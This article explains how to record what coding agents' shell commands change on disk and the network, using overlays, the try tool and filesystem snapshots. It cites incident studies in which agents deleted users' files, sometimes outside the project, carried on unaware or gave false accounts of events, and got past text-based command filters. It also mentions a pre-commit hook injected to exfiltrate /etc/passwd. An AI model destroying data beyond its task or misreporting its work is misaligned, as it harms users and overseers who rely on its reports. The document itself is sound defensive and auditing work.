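# Recording what a coding agent's shell commands actually change

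## What a shell command changes that the agent's transcript leaves out

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. The model only produces text. A separate program called the harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, finds structured requests in that text, carries them out on the user's computer and returns the results to the model. Each request is a tool call. The harness logs the tool calls and their output in a transcript, which is often the only record a user has of what the agent did.

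Most harnesses offer the model a shell tool, which runs any command line the model writes, such as a test suite, a package installation or a script from the project. Such a command can change files, start other programs and contact other computers. An effect here means any change or contact that a command causes outside its own memory. Effects appear in the transcript only if some program happens to print them. Anyone who wants to undo a bad session, trace a leak or check an agent's report of its own work has to record the effects separately, with help from the operating system.

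### From tool call to process tree

According to *Bash tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the model makes a shell tool call by returning a block that names a command, such as `ls *.py`. The application runs the command in a bash process and sends back whatever it printed, with ordinary output and error messages combined. The page's sample code keeps one bash process alive, writes each command to its input followed by an `echo` of a random marker, and reads lines until the marker appears, without checking what changed on disk.

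According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts a separate process for each command and carries over the working directory but not the environment variables. Some harnesses return an exit code, the number a program uses to signal success (zero) or failure, along with the output; Open Agent Tools Coder's *Source code for oats.tool.bash* is a small open-source example. Extra logging may not add much. Anthropic advises developers to keep an audit trail, but its sample code stores the command and the first 200 characters of output, which can be less than the transcript already holds.

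A running program, called a process, cannot reach the disk or the network directly. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call. On Linux, `openat` opens a file, `unlinkat` removes one, `execve` loads a new program into a process, and `connect` opens a network connection. Almost every effect starts with a system call from some process, so many recording methods work at the point where processes call the kernel.

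The shell runs a program by making a copy of itself, which then loads the program. That program can start others in the same way. For example, a package manager may start an interpreter, a second shell and a compiler. A process and everything it starts, directly or indirectly, form a process tree. Each process has its own number and a record of its parent's number. If the parent exits first, Linux gives the orphan a new parent, usually process 1, so a recorder that later tries to rebuild the tree from parent numbers loses that branch. Linux control groups, or cgroups, keep this grouping more reliably because new child processes join their parent's group automatically and stay in it if the parent exits.

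A log of write calls alone doesn't contain the paths of the files written. When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a small number, the file descriptor, which later reads and writes use instead of the path. Child processes inherit open descriptors, so in `date > log.txt` the shell opens `log.txt` and `date` writes to descriptor 1 without ever handling the name. The name is also separate from the file itself. A filesystem keeps a file's owner, permissions and content location in an inode, and directories map names to inodes. One inode can have several names (hard links), and a name can be reassigned to a different inode.

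Even a full path identifies a file only within a namespace, a Linux mechanism that gives a group of processes its own view of mounts, process numbers or the network. Containers use namespaces, so a file that a containerised program opens as `/work/out.txt` may be `/home/ana/project/out.txt` on the host.

Finally, some work happens outside the agent's process tree. When an agent runs `docker run`, the Docker client only sends a request to the Docker daemon, a long-running background service, which arranges for the container to start. In a standard installation, the container's processes are in neither the agent's process tree nor its cgroup.

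### What shipped products keep

Several harnesses save copies of files so that the user can return to an earlier point in a session. Anthropic writes in its documentation that Claude Code's checkpointing feature "does not track files modified by bash commands" and that a rewind cannot undo those changes. The rewind menu offers to restore code only where a checkpoint has tracked changes, so the option does not appear after a stretch in which the agent worked only through the shell. Checkpoints also usually omit edits by subagents (secondary agents that the main one starts), and a restore skips files that are symbolic or hard links.

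Anthropic notes an exception for developers who use the same mechanism from their own programs: a rewind does undo what `sed -i` did to a file if the harness's Write or Edit tool had modified that file earlier in the main conversation. This happens because the harness copies a file before its own tool edits it, and restoring that copy removes all later changes to the file, whichever program made them.

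Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, also copies a file each time one of its built-in tools modifies it. According to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, it "does not track file changes made by MCP tools or bash commands". (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for attaching outside tools to an agent.) Restoring a checkpoint can also discard changes Kiro didn't make, such as those from a code formatter the user ran on a file Kiro had already copied. Tabnine describes the same limit on tracking shell commands for its command-line agent, where only file-editing tools trigger an automatic checkpoint. Cline, by contrast, commits the project's files to a shadow Git repository after every tool use, including shell commands.

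These are undo features, but an audit log at the same level misses the same changes. The harness implements its edit tool itself, so it has the path and the new content before an edit runs, but for a shell command it has only the command string.

Prempti, an experimental project from the team behind the open-source security monitor Falco, shows what checking a command's text can catch and what it can miss. *Introducing Prempti* (Grasso, May 2026) describes a hook that runs before each tool call and passes Falco the tool's name, the command text, any file path and the working directory. Falco checks these against written rules and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask the user. One sample rule blocks commands that feed text straight into a shell by searching for `| sh`, `| bash` and `| zsh`. The version published by CNCF (the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Falco) has seven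 patterns, because the pipe also works without a space and bash has another syntax that does the same thing. None of the seven matches a command that saves a download to disk and then runs `bash install.sh`.

Grasso acknowledges that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Falco receives only two command lines, one that calls the compiler and one that starts the finished program. Neither shows which files the program then opens or which connections it makes. To record those, Grasso and the project page, Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, refer Linux users to Falco's separate kernel-level monitoring.

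### Evidence from 290 public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the operating-systems conference SOSP, examines what happens when agents misuse their access to files. "YOLO mode" is users' name for running an agent with approvals switched off. The study gathered 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026: 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 forum threads, 18 blog posts and 11 entries from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses. The researchers dropped duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

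They sorted the rest into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack path and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They first analysed 100 reports by hand to define the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, so its labels could be compared with the manual ones on the first 100, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. Their description of the method doesn't include how often the agent and the humans agreed, so differences of a few points between categories deserve little weight.

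The impact figures come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the answer was unknown. Harm reached beyond the project directory in 42% of cases, affecting system files, the user's other files or secrets such as keys. A recorder limited to the project directory would have missed this harm. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account of events in 11%. The harm was unrecoverable in 40% of cases, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%.

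Zhong and colleagues found that 52 of the 290 reports involved what they call an effect-blind filter, a safeguard that checked the text of a command rather than what the command did. Such a filter can miss other commands with the same effect. For example, a rule against `rm` does not block `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`. It can also miss some of the effects a single command can have. A flaw in Claude Code's parsing of `sed`, a text-editing program, let commands that had passed as read-only write arbitrary files. The *Study breakdown* on YoloFS's website gives slightly different totals (55 for bypassed text filters) and lists another 22 reports in which the rollback feature tracked only built-in tools.

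In one incident from the collection, a developer reported in October 2025 that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` starting from the root directory and deleted every file he owned. Zhong and colleagues note that the logs did not capture the exact command. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts that the logs did contain thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system directories. (Docker sells a sandbox for agents, so its choice of stories is not neutral.) `rm -rf` normally prints an error for a file it cannot delete and nothing for a file it does delete, so the output listed only files that survived.

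These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm. People choose whether to file a report and mostly do so when something has gone badly wrong, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions took place alongside the 290 reported cases. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Cursor for 37, but the difference may reflect the number of users or the openness of the issue tracker as much as the software. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where their awareness was known. That share is surely inflated, because harm that nobody notices, which matters most for recording, rarely gets reported.

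A small controlled test in the same paper avoids this problem, though its tasks are artificial. Zhong and colleagues built 11 tiny projects in which a routine command, such as a linter or a clean-up script, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each failed 10 of the 11. Gemini CLI failed nine and could not run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user each time for permission to leave its sandbox, but the prompt showed only the command, not its hidden effects. When Claude Code ran on YoloFS, a filesystem the researchers built, it received a list of changed files after each command and reversed the damage unprompted in eight cases. In the other three it judged the changes normal, even when a deployment script had deleted the source directory. YoloFS also provided a way to undo changes, so the test does not separate the benefit of that from the benefit of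 the list. The results do suggest that agents often miss damage because the command's output gives no sign of it, and that they can still misjudge the changes when given a list.

### A test script with eight effects

The following script, `setup.sh`, is the test script from here on. It has eight known effects, which makes it easier to check claims about what a recording method catches. The script assumes Linux, a Docker image already on the machine, an npm configuration that lets packages run install scripts, and a test server in place of the example address.

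```bash
#!/bin/bash
sed -i 's/debug=false/debug=true/' app.conf               # 1
rm -r scratch/                                            # 2
t=$(mktemp); date > "$t"; rm "$t"                         # 3
npm install -g ./demo-tool.tgz                            # 4 and 5
curl -sS -o /dev/null -F f=@app.conf https://upload.example/   # 6
docker run --rm -v "$PWD":/work alpine \
  sh -c 'echo built > /work/out.txt'                      # 7
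(crontab -l 2>/dev/null
 echo "$(date -d '+1 hour' '+%M %H') * * * date >> $HOME/notes.txt"
) | crontab -                                             # 8
```

The directory `scratch/` is untracked, so Git has no copy of it. The install script in the `demo-tool` package appends a line to `~/.bashrc`, which bash reads when an interactive shell starts. The last command adds an entry to the schedule of cron, the daemon that runs commands at set times.

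| No. | Effect | Process responsible | On disk when the script ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites a config file | `sed` | Changed file |
| 2 | Deletes an untracked directory | `rm` | Directory missing |
| 3 | Writes and removes a temporary file | The shell, `date`, `rm` | Nothing |
| 4 | Installs a package globally | `npm` | New files outside the project |
| 5 | Adds a line to the shell startup file | A shell that `npm` started | Changed file in the home directory |
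| 6 | Uploads a file over HTTPS | `curl` | Nothing |
| 7 | Writes into the project from a container | A process started through the Docker daemon | New file in the project |
| 8 | Changes another file an hour later | `crontab` now, the cron daemon later | New cron entry only |

If an agent runs `bash setup.sh` and everything succeeds, the transcript will contain the command, a line or two from npm about an added package, and perhaps an exit code of zero. If the agent had read the script first, the transcript would also include the script's text, and a careful reader could predict seven of the effects from it. Effect 5 would still be missing, because its cause is inside the package.

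### State comparison and event tracing

There are two basic ways to record such effects. State comparison captures the files before and after the session and lists the differences. Event tracing logs each operation as it happens, with its time and the process that performed it.

For effect 1, a comparison shows that `app.conf` changed and, if it kept the old content, which line. A trace shows more steps, because `sed -i` reads `app.conf`, writes the new text to a temporary file in the same directory, and renames that file over the original, so the name now points to a new inode. The trace also shows that a `sed` process started by the script's shell did all of this, while a comparison doesn't show whether the change came from that process or from a text editor the user had open at the same moment.

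A comparison can't detect effects 3 and 6, or an upload of credentials, because they leave nothing behind. A trace can catch them if it covers network calls as well as file calls. For effect 7, a comparison of the project directory finds `out.txt` whichever process wrote it, but a trace confined to the agent's process tree ends at the Docker client's message to the daemon and misses the write. Both methods miss effect 8 if they stop when the script does, except for the cron entry itself, which is outside the project.

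The methods also differ in whether they can be used to restore deleted files. A trace of effect 2 can list every file that `rm` removed from `scratch/`, in order and to the millisecond, but it can't recover their contents because a deletion call doesn't include them. Restoring the directory requires a copy of its files from before the command ran.

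## Listing changed files with an overlay filesystem

An overlay filesystem keeps the old files needed to restore `scratch/`, because it writes every change to a separate directory, the upper layer, and leaves the originals unaltered. Programs still see what looks like an ordinary directory tree. When the command ends, a recorder only has to examine the paths in the upper layer, usually a tiny fraction of the disk.

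Linux includes an overlay filesystem named OverlayFS. Docker and other container software use it to let many containers share one base image.

### How OverlayFS stores a change

Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes an arrangement of four directories. The lower directory holds the original files. The upper directory receives the changes. OverlayFS uses the work directory for its own bookkeeping, and this directory must start empty and sit on the same filesystem as the upper one. The merged directory is the combined view, and the agent's command has to run there. For a project in `/home/ana/project`, the mount command could be:

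```bash
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/home/ana/project,upperdir=/var/tmp/up,workdir=/var/tmp/work \
  /mnt/project
```

When a program looks up a name in the merged directory, OverlayFS checks both layers. If both have a directory with that name, it combines their lists of entries. Otherwise an entry in the upper layer hides the one below it. A program that only reads a file gets the original.

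The first time a program opens an original file for writing or changes its permissions, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper layer, a step called copy-up. It creates any missing parent directories, creates the file with the same owner, permissions and modification time, then copies the data and the extended attributes (small named values that a filesystem stores alongside a file). If a program adds one line to a 2 GB log file, OverlayFS therefore copies all 2 GB first, unless the filesystem can share blocks between files. Later writes go straight to the copy.

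When a program deletes a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS leaves the original in place and hides it with a whiteout, a character device with device number 0/0 and the same name. If a program deletes a directory and creates a new one in its place, the old contents would show through, so OverlayFS marks the new directory as opaque by setting its extended attribute `trusted.overlay.opaque` to `y`. Only privileged processes can read attributes that start with `trusted.`, so mounts by ordinary users can use the prefix `user.overlay.` instead. A recorder should check for both prefixes.

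The optional `redirect_dir` feature changes how OverlayFS records a renamed directory in the upper layer. By default, renaming a directory from the lower layer fails with `EXDEV`, the same error a program gets when it tries to rename a file across two disks, and `mv` then copies the whole tree. With `redirect_dir` on, OverlayFS copies up the directory without its contents, moves it to the new name and stores the old path in the `trusted.overlay.redirect` attribute. The files inside stay in the lower layer, so a recorder that ignores the attribute reports an empty new directory.

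The other feature, `metacopy`, applies when a program changes only a file's owner or permissions. OverlayFS then copies up the metadata without the data and marks the file with another attribute. It copies the data later if a program opens the file for writing. Until then, a recorder that reads the file directly from the upper layer finds no data and may report that the contents were removed. Reading the file through the merged directory or mounting with `metacopy=off` avoids this mistake.

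### From the upper layer to a list of changes

After the command finishes, the recorder walks the upper layer from its root directory down and compares each entry with the one at the same path in the lower layer, if there is one.

| Entry in the upper layer | Same path in the lower layer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whiteout | Anything | Deleted |
| File, link or directory | Nothing | Created |
| Any type | A different type | Replaced |
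| Opaque directory | Directory | Replaced |
| Ordinary directory | Directory | Modified if its own metadata differs, otherwise none |
| File or link | Same type | Modified if content or metadata differs, otherwise none |

The recorder often gives an ordinary directory no label, because OverlayFS created it only to hold a changed file further down. When a directory is opaque, the recorder treats everything under it in the upper layer as created and everything in the lower directory as deleted. It must check that the opaque attribute's value is `y`, because `x` does not hide the lower directory.

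Existing tools follow similar rules. According to *Package overlayfs-tools* on ManKier, a Linux manual site, the package's comparison tool shows an opaque directory as the deletion of the old directory and the addition of a new one. It shows a change of owner or permissions only as modified. If there are several lower layers, the recorder has to search them all. Debian's *changes.go*, a source file from container-storage software, labels a path as added unless it finds the path in an earlier layer. It also checks those layers for whiteouts, since a file that an earlier layer deleted counts as new if it reappears.

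To try the procedure on effects 1 and 2, suppose the first two commands of the test script have run in `/mnt/project`. A listing of the upper layer then gives each entry's type and path:

```bash
$ find /var/tmp/up -mindepth 1 -printf '%y %P\n'
f app.conf
c scratch
```

The first entry, `app.conf`, is a regular file. `sed -i` created its temporary file directly in the upper layer and then renamed it to `app.conf`, so there was no copy-up and the temporary name is gone. The recorder finds a regular file at the same path in `/home/ana/project`, compares the two and labels the path modified. Running `diff` on the two files shows the changed line.

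The second entry is a whiteout. `rm -r` deleted every file in `scratch/` and then the directory itself, but the upper layer contains a single marker however many files there were. The recorder labels the directory "deleted" and gets the names of the lost files from `/home/ana/project/scratch`, where they still exist. Brown permits changes to the upper layer while the overlay is unmounted, so removing the whiteout then restores the directory. If the script had then created a new `scratch/` with one file in it, the upper layer would contain an opaque directory, and the recorder would label it "replaced".

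### Errors and gaps in the list

An entry can appear in the upper layer even if nothing changed. OverlayFS copies a file up when a program opens it for writing, even if the program then writes nothing. `sed -i` also creates an entry when its pattern matches nothing, because it rewrites the file anyway. If `app.conf` had already contained `debug=true`, the upper layer would still have a new `app.conf` with identical content. The recorder therefore has to compare the bytes of the upper and lower versions. The command described in ManKier's *overlay* has a `vacuum` option that removes files that OverlayFS copied up but no program modified.

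Renaming a file leaves a whiteout at the old path and a file at the new one, so it looks like a deletion and a creation. A recorder can pair the two by matching the new file's contents to the deleted file's, but this is a guess, because copying a file and deleting the original has the same result.

Like any state comparison, the upper layer shows only the end result, without intermediate versions, the order of the changes or the processes responsible. An overlay still narrows down which processes could have made the changes more than a before-and-after comparison of the project would, because only processes that work in the merged directory can add to the upper layer. A save from the user's text editor, which writes to the original directory, doesn't appear in the agent's list.

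According to Brown, OverlayFS does not allow changes to the lower directory while the overlay is mounted, and its behaviour after such a change is undefined, though it will not crash. A user who saves edits to the project while the agent works in an overlay breaks this rule. The Docker daemon in effect 7 also breaks it if it writes `out.txt` to the real project directory, and the overlay's list misses that file too. Programs outside the overlay cannot see the agent's changes until someone applies them. A recorder can avoid that delay by letting commands change the real files and saving the old versions in a side directory.

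Some commands behave differently in an overlay. If a file has two hard-linked names, copy-up normally breaks the link, so an edit under one name no longer appears under the other. An overlay also leaves out any other filesystem mounted inside the lower directory. If the user has attached a second disk at `/home/ana/project/data`, the agent sees the first disk's directory at that path instead, which is often empty.

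### The try command

An overlay on the project directory also misses the global installation and the edit to `~/.bashrc` in effects 4 and 5. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, OSDI 2026) presents `try`, a Linux command that covers nearly the whole filesystem and needs no root privileges. A user can put `try` in front of any command, which then runs with a view of the real system. Afterward, `try` lists the changed paths, and the user decides whether to apply the changes.

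One of their examples is a script that a language model might write to clean up its own directory:

```bash
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

If the user runs the script as `sh delete.sh`, the expression `${0%/*}` yields the script's name instead of a directory. The `cd` then fails, the quoted text is empty, and `rm` receives `/*`, which matches everything in the root directory. Under `try`, the user sees a list of changes that begins with `/home (deleted)` and can reject them.

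OverlayFS does not allow the upper directory to be inside the lower one, so `try` cannot use `/` as a single lower directory. Instead, it makes a separate overlay for each top-level directory, such as `/etc`, `/usr` and `/home`. To mount these without root, it first enters new Linux namespaces. In a user namespace, an ordinary user can appear as root and mount filesystems without gaining extra power over the rest of the machine. `try` then sets up `/proc` and a few device files, makes the assembled tree the command's root directory and starts the command, whose child processes all inherit the same view.

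If a top-level directory has other filesystems mounted inside it, the overlay mount can fail. The kernel doesn't let an unprivileged user detach those filesystems, because that could expose files hidden beneath them. In that case `try` uses mergerfs, a separate union filesystem, to present the directory and everything mounted in it as one tree, and puts the overlay on top of that tree.

To apply the changes, `try` walks the upper layer, visiting parents before children. It creates or replaces files, deletes the original wherever it finds a whiteout, and replaces the whole directory wherever it finds an opaque one. The user can include or exclude specific paths. A selection can be inconsistent, for example if it includes a file but not the new directory that contains it. `try` then prints a warning, and the layer can stay on disk for another attempt.

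Runs can also build on each other. In one example, the first run compiles `c.c` and keeps `c.o` in a named layer without applying it. A second run stacked on that layer links `c.o` into a program, although `c.o` doesn't exist on the real disk. A harness could give every tool call its own upper layer on top of the earlier ones this way. The layers wouldn't show the order of changes within a call, but `try` can optionally log system calls to capture that.

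### Benchmarks and limits of try

Lamprou and colleagues ran 25 benchmarks in five groups. They compared running each one under `try`, without `try`, and in a fully isolated Docker container. The Docker times include creating the container, copying the input in, running the command, copying the results out and removing the container.

| Group (five benchmarks each) | Slowdown against the run without `try` | Speedup against Docker |
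|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1 to 1.9 times | 1.3 to 225.7 times |
| Shell programs with dependencies between steps | 1.0 to 1.7 times | 1.1 to 18.7 times |
| Git repositories with risky pre-commit hooks | 1.0 to 1.3 times | 1.4 to 4.2 times |
| Commands that have their own dry-run mode | 4.9 to 82.6 times | 1.2 to 3.2 times |
| Unix utilities run in many configurations | 1.7 to 8.3 times | 1.6 to 2.2 times |

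The scripts in the first group are the most similar to an agent's shell commands. They update the timestamps of 10,000 files, compress 10,000 files, search 100 directories of 10,000 files each, filter a log of 10 million lines and sort a file of the same length. Sorting had the smallest slowdown (1.1 times) and filtering the log had the largest (1.9 times).

The 225.7-times speedup comes from the directory search, which only prints names. Docker had to copy the files in before the search could start, whereas `try` read them in place. Many developers instead give a container direct access to their project directory. That avoids the copying but lets the container change the real files, so the comparison is fair only for users who want the originals protected.

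The paper gives an overall slowdown of 1.0 to 8.3 times, but its results table lists 69.8 times for `git clean` and 82.6 times for `patch`. Both are dry-run tests, which use the command's own simulation mode as the baseline. That mode touches no files and took 0.03 seconds on average, while `try` took 0.26 seconds to run the real command and then discard the changes. The overall range appears to leave these cases out because their baseline isn't a normal run, though the paper doesn't say so.

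Most of that overhead is fixed. A test program that created no files took 165 ms under `try`, including 42 ms to mount the overlays and 37 ms to create directories. This is short compared with the several seconds an agent might spend composing each tool call. Creating many files takes longer. A program that created 10,000 small files ran for 11 seconds, including 6.3 seconds to leave the namespace at the end.

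In all 25 benchmarks, the output was correct and applying the changes produced the same filesystem as a run without `try`, which the researchers confirmed with checksums of the whole file tree. In the dry-run group, `try` reported the same effects as the built-in dry-run mode for three of the five commands. For `rename`, it listed a deletion and a creation. For `rsync`, its report was more complete than the built-in one, which omitted effects when `rsync` was set to write a log file. In the pre-commit tests, an injected hook tried to append `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, to the project's README, but failed because the researchers had configured `try` to hide that file.

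These results cover mistakes and ordinary programs. Lamprou and colleagues exclude programs designed to get around `try`. The project's README on GitHub, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns that network access stays on by default. The upload in effect 6 would therefore reach the server before the user saw any list, unless the user had turned on the option that blocks all network access.

The namespaces also impose limits. A command under `try` appears to run as root but cannot switch to another user or work on other users' files. It can ignore write permissions on files, which may hide an error that a normal run would produce. Lamprou and colleagues name npm as a program that may behave differently when it appears to be running as root, so effect 4 might differ under `try`. Commands cannot send signals to processes outside, and physical devices and special filesystems such as `/proc`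 can cause problems. Several students have nevertheless run whole agent sessions under `try` and reviewed the changes at the end.

### One layer per command

If a whole session shares one upper layer, the changes from all its tool calls are mixed together. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) stacks two union filesystems to separate the changes made by each command. ShellVis is a prototype editor aid that reruns a shell script each time the user saves it and displays the effects of each line. Every command writes to the top filesystem. When the command ends, ShellVis scans the top layer for changes, moves them into the second filesystem and clears the top layer for the next command. The real files do not change.

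On the test script, this method would list `app.conf` under the `sed` line and `scratch/` under the `rm` line. It would list everything that npm and its install script wrote under the npm line, because it groups changes by script command rather than by process. Horowitz and Heer acknowledge that it can assign a change to the wrong command if several commands write at the same time.

The ShellVis prototype is not safe for general use. It runs on macOS, which has no namespaces and no built-in union filesystem, and an absolute path such as `/home/ana/notes.txt` leads to the real file. One script took 3.5 seconds with the prototype instead of 0.5, but messages between the script and the ShellVis server took up most of the extra time, so little can be concluded about how much time the layers add.

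On Linux, OverlayFS can't change its list of layers while mounted, so adding a layer for each tool call requires unmounting it first. Unmounting fails while any process has a file open or its working directory in the mount. A harness that keeps one shell alive between calls would hit this every time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction with a modified OverlayFS module. DeltaBox is a sandbox for agents that try several solutions and often go back to an earlier state, so it saves process memory as well as files.

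At each checkpoint, DeltaBox sends the kernel one request, which turns the current upper layer into a read-only layer and puts an empty one on top. To roll back, DeltaBox selects an earlier set of layers and adds a new upper layer. Because a process may still have a file open from before the switch, DeltaBox stores a generation number with each inode. If the number is out of date when the process next writes to the file, the kernel looks the file up again and copies it into the new upper layer, so the frozen layer doesn't change.

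Dong and colleagues measured the switch on replayed sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The filesystem part took 0.07 ms for a checkpoint and 0.19 ms for a rollback, compared with 143 ms and 334 ms for a baseline that took file snapshots with `rsync`. They built the layers for rollback, not reporting, but each frozen layer also contains the net file changes since the previous checkpoint.

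DeltaBox can save memory by skipping the process snapshot after commands whose text looks read-only, such as `cat` or `grep`. It still switches layers if the upper layer has changed, so the record includes file changes made by a command wrongly classified as read-only.

The layers cover only the task's repository, so they would miss effects 4 and 5. File lookups also slow down as layers accumulate, and OverlayFS accepts at most 500 layers. The test sessions never needed more than 15, but a long agent session could reach the limit unless the recorder merged old layers.

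Background processes remain a problem even when the switch is instant, because a layer contains whatever changed during an interval. If an agent starts a development server in its third tool call and the server writes a cache file during the fifth, the file ends up in the fifth call's layer.

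## Comparing filesystem snapshots taken before and after a session

An overlay records only changes made by commands that run inside its merged directory, and the user must not edit the original files during the session. Snapshots remove both restrictions. The agent works on the real files, the recorder takes one snapshot before the session and one after it, and a comparison of the two shows what changed. This requires a copy-on-write filesystem such as ZFS, Btrfs or Apple's APFS. The common Linux filesystem ext4 has no built-in snapshots, so its users need a substitute such as a shadow Git repository.

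### Why snapshots are quick to take and compare

When a program changes a file on ZFS or Btrfs, the filesystem normally writes the new data to a free block instead of overwriting the old one. It then writes a new version of the block that pointed to the old data, and so on up to the root of the tree. The old root still leads to the old version of every file. To take a snapshot, the filesystem keeps that root and doesn't free the blocks below it. It copies no file data, so the size of the files has little effect on how long a snapshot takes.

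ZFS groups writes into numbered transactions, and every pointer to a block includes the number of the transaction that wrote the block. Suppose the earlier snapshot dates from transaction 5,000. To find later changes, ZFS starts at the newer snapshot's root and skips every block written in transaction 5,000 or before. It can also skip everything below those blocks, because changing a block creates new versions of all the blocks above it. Btrfs does much the same with numbers it calls generations. The comparison therefore takes time in proportion to the amount of change rather than the number of files.

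A snapshot has to wait for recent writes to reach the disk. Zhao (2026) timed snapshots on Btrfs for *Aegis OS*, a system that gives each coding agent its own copy of a project. A snapshot took 27.9 ms just after a program had written 1,000 files, but 2.1 ms for a 10,000-file project already on disk. Agents' commands often write files, so 27.9 ms is the more realistic figure for a snapshot taken at the end of a command.

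### ZFS

ZFS divides its storage into datasets, each with its own mount point and snapshots. If the project has a dataset named `tank/project`, the procedure is:

```bash
zfs snapshot tank/project@before
(cd /tank/project && bash setup.sh)
zfs snapshot tank/project@after
zfs diff -F tank/project@before tank/project@after
```

Ubuntu's *zfs-diff* lists four change codes: `-` for removed, `+` for created, `M` for modified and `R` for renamed. The `-F` option adds a column for the file type. According to OpenZFS's *zfs-diff*, the command can also compare a snapshot with the current contents, so the `@after` snapshot is optional. If `scratch/` contained one file, the test script would produce output like this, though the order may vary:

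```
M  /  /tank/project/
-  F  /tank/project/app.conf
-  /  /tank/project/scratch
-  F  /tank/project/scratch/notes.md
+  F  /tank/project/app.conf
+  F  /tank/project/out.txt
```

The config file appears twice because `zfs diff` matches files by inode, and `sed -i` replaced the inode. A recorder should merge a removal and a creation at the same path into one modification. It can then compare the new file with the old one, which is still at `/tank/project/.zfs/snapshot/before/app.conf`. The snapshot also contains `scratch/`, so one `cp -a` command undoes effect 2.

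A real rename keeps the file's inode, so matching by inode helps detect it. ZFS reports both the old and new paths, whereas a recorder using an overlay has to infer the rename from the files' contents. The sample output in Debian's *zfs-diff* also lists a file with a new hard link as modified and shows the change in link count beside it.

Each dataset needs its own comparison. Effects 4 and 5 appear only if the recorder also takes snapshots of the datasets that contain the global npm directory and the user's home directory.

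### Btrfs

Btrfs has subvolumes instead of datasets. Its `btrfs send` command, which people mainly use for backups, can compare two read-only snapshots and write out the operations that turn the older one into the newer one. The `--no-data` option omits file contents, and `btrfs receive --dump` prints the operations without carrying them out. If the project is a subvolume and `.snap` is an existing directory on the same filesystem, root can run:

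```bash
cd /home/ana/project
btrfs subvolume snapshot -r . ../.snap/before
bash setup.sh
btrfs subvolume snapshot -r . ../.snap/after
btrfs send --no-data -p ../.snap/before ../.snap/after |
  btrfs receive --dump
```

For effects 1 and 2, a shortened version of the output could be:

```
unlink         ./after/app.conf
rename         ./after/scratch            dest=./after/o259-9-0
unlink         ./after/o259-9-0/notes.md
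rmdir          ./after/o259-9-0
mkfile         ./after/o300-15-0
rename         ./after/o300-15-0          dest=./after/app.conf
update_extent  ./after/app.conf           offset=0 len=412
```

These instructions rebuild the newer snapshot, and the script never performed them in this form. Btrfs generated the names starting with `o` from inode and generation numbers to keep the steps from colliding. A recorder has to apply the operations to a list of paths and report the result, which here is a modified `app.conf` and a deleted `scratch/`.

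A Btrfs snapshot leaves out the contents of nested subvolumes, which appear in it as empty directories, so changes inside them are missing from the stream. Ordinary users can create subvolumes, so a program could add one during the session. The recorder should therefore list the subvolumes again at the end.

### APFS and file clones

On macOS, `tmutil localsnapshot` takes a snapshot, and `mount_apfs` makes it readable as a directory. Apple appears to offer no public command that lists changed paths from the snapshot's own metadata, as `zfs diff` does. The recorder has to walk both trees, for example with `diff`:

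```bash
tmutil localsnapshot
tmutil listlocalsnapshots /        # prints the snapshot's name
mkdir /tmp/before
# run the session, then:
sudo mount_apfs -o ro -s SNAPSHOT_NAME /System/Volumes/Data /tmp/before
diff -rq /tmp/before/Users/ana/project /Users/ana/project
```

For the same edits, `diff` reports that the two versions of `app.conf` differ and that `scratch` exists only in the older tree. macOS deletes these snapshots after about a day, or sooner if the disk fills up, so the recorder should copy out any old files that will be needed later.

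APFS can also clone a file or a directory. A clone shares the original's blocks until one of them changes, so it can serve as a copy from before the session. Zhao compared several ways to copy a project of 1,000 files and 78 MB:

| Method | macOS, APFS | Linux, Btrfs |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis OS | 6.3 ms | 15.6 ms |
| `cp` with cloning | 99 ms | 9.7 ms |
| `git worktree add` | 125 ms | 57 ms |
| `rsync -a` | 335 ms | 82 ms |

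On APFS, Aegis OS clones a whole directory in one system call. The time depends mainly on the number of files, with 100 files taking 0.71 ms and 300 taking 1.85 ms. Linux has no such call, so Aegis OS clones file by file there, which is slower than plain `cp`.

Aegis OS skips `.git`, `target` and `node_modules`. This saves time, but a recorder that skipped them would have no earlier version of a Git hook or an installed package to compare with the later one.

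A comparison of clones can also avoid reading most files. Zhao cut the comparison time from 542 ms to 7.0 ms on Btrfs by skipping files whose size and modification time had not changed. Files modified within two seconds of the cloning are not skipped, because a quick second edit could leave the same timestamp. The shortcut misses an edit if a program rewrites a file at the same length and then restores its old modification time. This does little harm in Aegis OS, where the agent edits a clone and the missed edit never reaches the real project. If the agent edits the real files, the change stays in place but is missing from the record.

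### Shadow Git repositories

A shadow repository stores its history outside the project, so it works on any filesystem and leaves the project's own Git history alone.

```bash
g="git --git-dir=/var/tmp/shadow.git --work-tree=/home/ana/project"
$g init -q && $g add -A && $g commit -qm before
bash setup.sh
$g add -A && $g diff --cached --name-status
```

Run from the project directory, this prints:

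```
M	app.conf
A	out.txt
D	scratch/notes.md
```

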